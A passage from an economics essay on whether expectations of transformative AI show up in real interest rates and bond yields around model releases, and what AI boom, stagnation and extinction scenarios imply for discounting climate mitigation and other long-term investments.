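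Trammell's other objection is that if AI brings remarkable new products, an extra dollar may remain valuable to people who are already rich. In their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish accept that in this case aligned AI would not raise real rates, although extinction risk still would. The same holds if people care only about consuming more than their neighbours, since a boom that raises everyone's consumption equally leaves them no more satisfied. They also concede that news which raises expected growth can lower rates if it makes growth uncertain enough.

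Long-term real rates have risen since the original post. The 30-year US real yield was about 2.95% in late September 2026 (Kotok, 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*), and the ten-year real yield was 2.95% in early December (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). If AI alone explained the 1.35-percentage-point rise in the 30-year yield since the end of 2022, the bound would imply at least a one-in-three chance of a boom or extinction within 30 years (own illustration).

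But rates have moved this much for other reasons. They rose by two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. In March 2026, when the 30-year rate was 2.75%, Halperin still thought it was far below the level it would reach if investors expected explosive growth soon. He added that borrowing to build data centers was probably already raising rates. In that case, AI would be raising rates even if investors did not expect a later boom.

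### Bond yields around AI releases

Measuring how yields change when AI news arrives can remove some of these other influences. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for US government bonds. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If such releases make investors expect a boom or extinction, yields should rise.

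Bond yields fell instead. At some maturities the average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points, and it lasted about six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. The declines began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

To check whether this could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they found p-values of 0.039 for a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release and 0.132 for a window of 30. The evidence is fairly strong for the short window but weak for the long one.

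They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the dates of 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the first group. Yields didn't rise around the second group, possibly because forecasters still became slightly more confident, on average, that human-level AI would arrive by 2040.

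Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found a different pattern after adding open models, which anyone can download. In a sample of 47 models, yields fell by about 0.1 points around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open one. The pooled effect was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved forecasts of general AI earlier and those that moved them later. If this is right, the falls around closed releases may have little to do with the pace of AI progress.

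The falls are also surprisingly large when added up. Thirty falls of 0.1 percentage points would total three points, yet the 30-year real rate rose from 1.6% to 2.75% between the end of 2022 and March 2026 (own illustration). Either other forces must have more than offset the effect of the releases, or the estimates overstate it.

Taken literally, the simplest model in Andrews and Farboodi's paper implies that each release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, at γ = 2, or the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. They consider these numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. Bond prices also count against the second reading as a full explanation. If only the probability of these extremes had changed, the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds of the same maturity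 would have changed by the same proportion, but at long maturities they did not.

Several other mechanisms could make good news about AI lower yields:

- **Unequal gains.** AI may enrich owners of stocks while the people who hold safe bonds lose income. In Caleb Maresca's model of this kind, growth rises from 2% to 11% but the risk-free rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).
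- **More saving.** If the gains go to wealthy households that save much of their income, the supply of savings grows and rates fall.
- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth would make it easier for the US to repay its debt. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth could lower Treasury yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in. However, Andrews and Farboodi saw no clear change in the cost of insuring against a US default.
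- **Fear of a survivable collapse.** In the four-scenario example, moving just 0.2 percentage points of probability from the boom to the collapse lowers the 30-year rate by 0.1 points (own illustration). Andrews and Farboodi find little role for uncertainty, but their calculation assumes that consumption follows a lognormal distribution, which fits a small chance of disaster poorly.

A low risk-free rate together with a high return on stocks could mean that investors fear a collapse, or that they expect a boom from which bondholders gain little. Either can raise the return on stocks relative to safe bonds, so stock prices may not separate the two explanations. In Gollier's calibration, the risk of a collapse raises the premium for bearing the economy's overall risk from 0.18% to 2.45%. Unequal gains raise the extra return on stocks from 6% to more than 20% in Maresca's model.

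## Does the lower rate strengthen the case for climate mitigation and other long-term investments?

The rates in the four-scenario example apply only to guaranteed benefits, which few real projects offer. The benefits of a railway, a hospital or a ton of avoided carbon emissions are larger in some futures than in others, and a project's value depends on how large its benefits are in the futures where people are poor.

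### Projects that pay in good times or bad

Gollier illustrates this with the previous section's example, in which consumption has a 10% chance of shrinking by 1% a year forever. He sets γ = 2 and compares three projects that each pay $1,000 on average in 100 years.

| Project | Payoff if consumption grows | Payoff if it declines | Value today | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payoff | $1,000 | $1,000 | $747 | 0.29% |
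| Pays mostly in the decline | $500 | $5,500 | $4,068 | −1.40% |
| Pays mostly in the growth scenario | $1,100 | $100 | $83 | 2.49% |

A century of decline leaves people with 37% of today's consumption, so a dollar received then is worth $7.39 today. If growth continues instead, that dollar is worth about a cent. Even the project that pays mostly in the growth scenario gets $74 of its $83 present value from its small payoff in the decline scenario.

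Economists summarize this pattern with a project's beta, the percentage change in its benefit when aggregate consumption is one percent higher. A sure payoff has a beta of zero. If growth follows a normal distribution, the discount rate for a project's expected benefit is:

discount rate = risk-free rate + beta × risk premium

Gollier uses 13 experts' forecasts of world growth to 2100 to derive a risk-free rate of 2.4% and a risk premium of 1.8% for benefits 90 years away. He and two colleagues estimated betas of 2.27 for American railways and −0.32 for hospitals, which give discount rates of about 6.5% and 1.8%. Earthquake-resistant buildings, military defence and adaptation to climate change are also likely to have low or negative betas, because they help most when things go badly.

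### Is cutting emissions a form of insurance?

The estimated benefit of cutting emissions depends heavily on the discount rate. The US Environmental Protection Agency put the social cost of carbon for 2020 at $120 per ton of carbon dioxide with a rate of 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. Whether the risk-free rate is the right one depends on the climate beta, which measures how the benefit of cutting emissions varies with consumption.

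Good arguments support both a positive and a negative beta for climate mitigation. If the main uncertainty is how badly warming will hurt the economy, the futures with the most climate damage are also the poorest. Cutting emissions then works like insurance, so the beta is negative. If the main uncertainty is productivity growth, richer futures have higher emissions, more warming and more property to damage, so the beta is positive.

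In *The climate beta*, Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018) compared these effects using DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the world economy. They ran 50,000 simulations with ten uncertain inputs, including productivity growth, the climate's sensitivity to carbon and the damage from warming. The beta was close to 1 for horizons up to about a century, because uncertainty about productivity outweighed the other uncertainties. Earlier models had produced a negative beta, but they included no uncertainty about growth before climate damage.

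The result depends heavily on DICE's assumption that damages are proportional to output. Gollier also considers a beta near 1 plausible because many climate damages are to health and life, and people's willingness to pay for safety rises roughly in line with income. He adds that the beta could be much lower if the climate is more uncertain than DICE assumes. Most economists in a 2023 survey by Gollier and two co-authors would still use a rate close to the risk-free one, which implies a beta near zero.

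Much of the argument for a declining rate does not carry over directly to a project with a beta of 1. Gollier (2014), in *Discounting and Growth*, pointed out that the risk premium may rise with the horizon. If mean growth is uncertain and normally distributed, the risk-free rate falls by ½γ²σ₀² for each extra year, while the premium rises by γσ₀². At γ = 2 the two changes are equal, so the rate for such a project is the same at every horizon (own illustration).

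However, a project with a higher beta can be worth more despite its higher discount rate, because benefits that rise with consumption are also larger on average in a growing economy. Dietz and colleagues show that, under the standard assumptions, a higher beta raises a project's present value whenever the beta exceeds γ − μ/σ². With growth of 2%, a volatility of 4% and γ = 2, that threshold is −10.5, which almost every project's beta exceeds. They conclude that a higher climate beta strengthens the case for cutting emissions, even though it raises the discount rate.

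This conclusion depends on a lasting decline being unlikely. In Gollier's two-state example, a $1,000 benefit that grows or shrinks with consumption is worth $359 today, while a certain $1,000 is worth $747 (own illustration).

### Climate damages in the AI scenarios

Take the earlier example with a 40% chance of a boom and a 12% chance of stagnation. Suppose that cutting emissions today prevents damages in 100 years, and that these damages are proportional to consumption and would be $1,000 at today's level. At γ = 2, preventing them is worth $185 today, compared with $308 without AI.

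*Own illustration: value today of preventing damages in 100 years, with δ = 0*

| Scenarios | Sure $1,000, γ = 2 | Proportional damages, γ = 2 | Proportional damages, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $215 | $308 | $1,000 |
| 40% boom | $129 | $185 | $1,000 |
| 40% boom that eliminates climate damages | $129 | $185 | $600 |
| 35% boom, 5% survivable collapse | $329 | $285 | $1,000 |
| 35% boom, 5% extinction | $129 | $185 | $950 |

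At γ = 2, the boom contributes almost nothing to the value of either the sure benefit or the climate benefit, because people would be about 22,000 times richer and even enormous damages would matter little to them. The 40% chance of a boom therefore lowers both values by 40%. About two-thirds of the $185 comes from stagnation, although its probability is only 12%.

Comparing the discount rates alone is misleading, because the damages with the higher rate are worth more today. Expected damages with the boom are $8.8 million, and their present value of $185 implies a discount rate of 10.8% a year. The sure $1,000 is discounted at the risk-free rate of only 2.05%, yet it is worth less than $185 today. Applying either rate to the other damage figure gives absurd answers. Discounting $1,000 at 10.8% gives two cents, and discounting $8.8 million at 2.05% gives $1.1 million (own illustration). When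 scenarios differ this much, it is safer to value the damages in each one separately and then average the results.

If climate damages are proportional to output, a poorer world loses less from warming. The chance of a survivable collapse therefore raises the value of preventing those damages by less than it raises the value of a sure benefit. Even with a 5% chance of collapse, preventing the damages is worth slightly less than it was without AI.

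The choice of γ matters even more. *Discounting and Climate Policy* (van der Ploeg, 2020) shows why with a formula for the social cost of carbon when damages are proportional to output: today's marginal damage divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. Under the Ramsey rule, that difference is δ + (γ − 1)g. At γ = 1, growth drops out because later generations' larger damages exactly offset the lower value of each dollar to them. At γ = 2, faster growth lowers the social cost of carbon. In the paper's central case, the cost is $24.70 per ton of carbon dioxide with 1.5% growth and $18.50 with 2%.

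At γ = 1, a boom leaves the value of mitigation unchanged unless it also makes carbon removal or adaptation so cheap that damages disappear. In that case, the value falls by 40%, the probability of the boom, from $1,000 to $600.

### Would faster growth from AI make warming worse?

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE and modelled two paths. On the modest path, AI has an effect like that of earlier information technology. On the revolutionary path, it resembles an industrial revolution and raises growth to 4.1% in 2100. With today's weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1°C of warming by 2100 on the modest path and 0.8°C on the revolutionary path. To offset its own emissions, AI would have to cut the carbon intensity of the world economy by around 28% and 90% respectively, which Ye and colleagues consider very difficult.

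MIT Sloan reports a similar result from En-ROADS, a climate simulation model. If AI eventually raised world output by 25%, expected warming in 2100 would rise from 3.3°C to 3.6°C.

The social cost of carbon does not simply rise with growth, though:

| Dollars per ton of carbon dioxide in 2100 | No AI | Modest AI | Revolutionary AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social cost with weak climate policy | 492 | 376 | 4,107 |
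| Optimal carbon tax | 356 | 291 | 557 |

Modest AI lowers the social cost of carbon because it helps people adapt, for example through better flood warnings. Without this help, the cost under weak policy would be $531. Revolutionary AI raises the cost more than eightfold under weak policy, but it raises the optimal tax by only about half. The damage from a ton emitted today therefore depends heavily on how strictly a richer world would limit its own emissions. Under optimal policy, revolutionary AI even lowers the social cost of carbon in the near term.

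Ye and colleagues also find that climate policy makes investing in AI more attractive, since warming would reduce the returns. On the revolutionary path, keeping warming below 2°C raises the optimal share of output invested in AI in 2100 from 5.1% to 12.7%. They show how damages might change in a boom, but because they treat each growth path as certain, they do not weigh the boom against the chance of stagnation, which provides most of the value at γ = 2.

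### Why not wait?

If most of the value comes from stagnation, a government might prefer to wait until it knows whether stagnation has arrived. Suppose a project costs $100 and guarantees $1,000 in 100 years. Investing now has a net value of $29. If the government could learn within ten years which scenario it faced and still buy the same payoff for $100, it would invest only if it faced stagnation, and waiting would have a net value of $108. Investing now would be better only if delay raised the project's cost in stagnation above about $760 (own illustration).

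This is a strong argument for postponing projects that governments can start later at a similar cost, such as many sea walls. It is weaker for emission cuts, because a ton emitted now stays in the atmosphere unless someone removes it, so cuts next decade do not replace cuts this year. Removal will also probably remain expensive if AI fails to make it cheap and the economy stagnates, which is when removal would be most valuable. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, add that AI's emissions are growing now, while its emission savings will take time. Even if AI later makes up for its emissions, the extra warming will persist for decades to millennia.

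### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

At the 30-year US real yield of 2.95%, $52 would grow to $1,000 in a century, which makes $129 look like a poor price for a sure $1,000. But the yield is guaranteed for only 30 years. If the economy stagnated and real rates then fell to zero, as the Ramsey rule implies with δ = 0, an investor would need about $410 today to have $1,000 in a century (own illustration). Bonds are therefore a much better alternative if real rates stay high in a stagnating economy.

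Some other public projects may have a stronger case than climate mitigation. A project that pays only in stagnation, with an expected payoff of $1,000, is worth $1,000 today, nearly eight times as much as the sure payoff (own illustration). Such projects could include research that AI would make redundant in a boom and some kinds of adaptation. The low risk-free rate therefore favours long-term investment in general, but it does not put climate mitigation ahead of these alternatives.

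### What if the gains from AI are unequal?

Average consumption is a poor guide if the people climate change harms do not share in the boom. Gollier argues that the aversion to inequality that justifies discounting should also apply within a generation.

Suppose the boom leaves some people at today's average consumption, and a quarter of the sure $1,000 goes to them. The value of the $1,000 then rises from $129 to $229, slightly above its value without AI. If a quarter of the proportional damages would fall on such people, the value of preventing those damages rises from $185 to $285 (own illustration). Both increases would largely disappear if the winners from AI shared enough of their wealth. A very rich society could also help poor people directly, which might do more for them than cutting emissions a century earlier.

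Recent models give little guidance on how income will be distributed a century from now. In Korinek, Jones and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), AI raises productivity and displaces workers, but the scenarios end in 2030. Ye and colleagues leave out income distribution.

### Does AI drive the discount rate to zero?

In the working paper *Artificially created scarcity*, Ayoki (2025) argued that the lower rate strengthens the case for climate mitigation and other long-term investments. Ayoki starts with the Ramsey rule and subtracts a term for the value of using AI to speed up long-term public projects such as carbon removal. By 2040, this term reduces the discount rate almost to zero, at 0.07%. If AI spreads more slowly, the rate is 1.1%.

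If AI helps finish a carbon removal plant ten years earlier, the plant is more valuable, and an analyst can count the extra benefits directly. But a sure dollar in 2100 is no more valuable to the people who receive it, so subtracting the gain from the discount rate is hard to justify. Doing so would credit the gain to every long-term project, including those AI does not speed up, and would count it twice for those it does.

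Ayoki also argues that the Ramsey rate approaches zero because consumption growth stays bounded. But bounded growth can still be positive, which would keep the rate above zero. In the AI scenarios above, the risk-free rate is low because AI might fail or do harm, whereas Ayoki's rate is lowest when AI succeeds.

Ayoki proposes testing the predicted rate against yields on 50-year inflation-linked bonds. The 30-year yield of 2.95% already fits the prediction poorly. If real rates were zero from 2040 onwards, they would have to average more than 6% until then to produce that yield (own illustration, ignoring any risk premium).

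### Preventing extinction

A discount rate is used to value a small extra benefit while holding the probabilities of the scenarios fixed, but preventing extinction changes those probabilities. In the four-scenario example, shifting some probability from the boom to extinction leaves the discount rate unchanged, even though one scenario has enormous wealth and the other has no people. To value prevention, a planner has to multiply the reduction in risk by the total welfare that extinction would destroy. That requires a judgment about how good people's lives are overall, as well as how much an extra dollar would help them.

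In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate how much consumption a planner would give up to avoid extinction risk if AI took over economic decisions and raised growth to 30% a year. With γ = 1 and δ = 3%, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, and 92% to avoid certain extinction 100 years after the takeover. The planner would give up about 25% even to remove a 1% immediate risk and a further 1% risk 50 years later.

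In their model, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45% to get 30% growth instead of 1.75% if γ = 1, but only 0.28% if γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% if γ = 2. When γ is above 1, welfare has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth would improve already good lives by only a limited amount.

The low figures depend on how good life is today. Growiec and Prettner's numbers imply that consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would add no welfare. If consumption were 100 times that level, the acceptable risk at γ = 1.5 would be about 6%, and at ten times it would be 20%. Willingness to pay at γ = 1 is less sensitive to this ratio and would fall from 87.5% to 77% at 100 times and 71% at ten times (own illustration).

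Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their calculation supports a large budget if the money would remove the risk. But they do not model how much risk a given amount of spending would remove, so the calculation cannot show how large the budget should be.

In an earlier paper, *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argued that acknowledging extinction risk may weaken the incentive to prevent it. People can partly offset the risk of their own death by having children, who will enjoy what they leave behind, but they can't offset the risk of extinction this way. A yearly extinction risk therefore acts like a higher δ. At 1% a year, it reduces the weight of welfare a century away to 37% of what it would otherwise be (own illustration). This weakens the case for long-term investments such as climate mitigation, unless they reduce the extinction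 risk itself.

Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe would lower the risk. The size of this exception depends on how long the danger lasts. If the risk is 1% every year forever, humanity can expect to survive about 100 more years, and eliminating this year's risk adds about one year. At 0.1%, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years, and eliminating this year's risk still adds about one. A year of protection is therefore worth no more when the permanent risk is higher. If the danger is temporary, however, removing a 10% risk saves a tenth of the future that would follow, and removing a 20% risk saves twice as much (own illustration).
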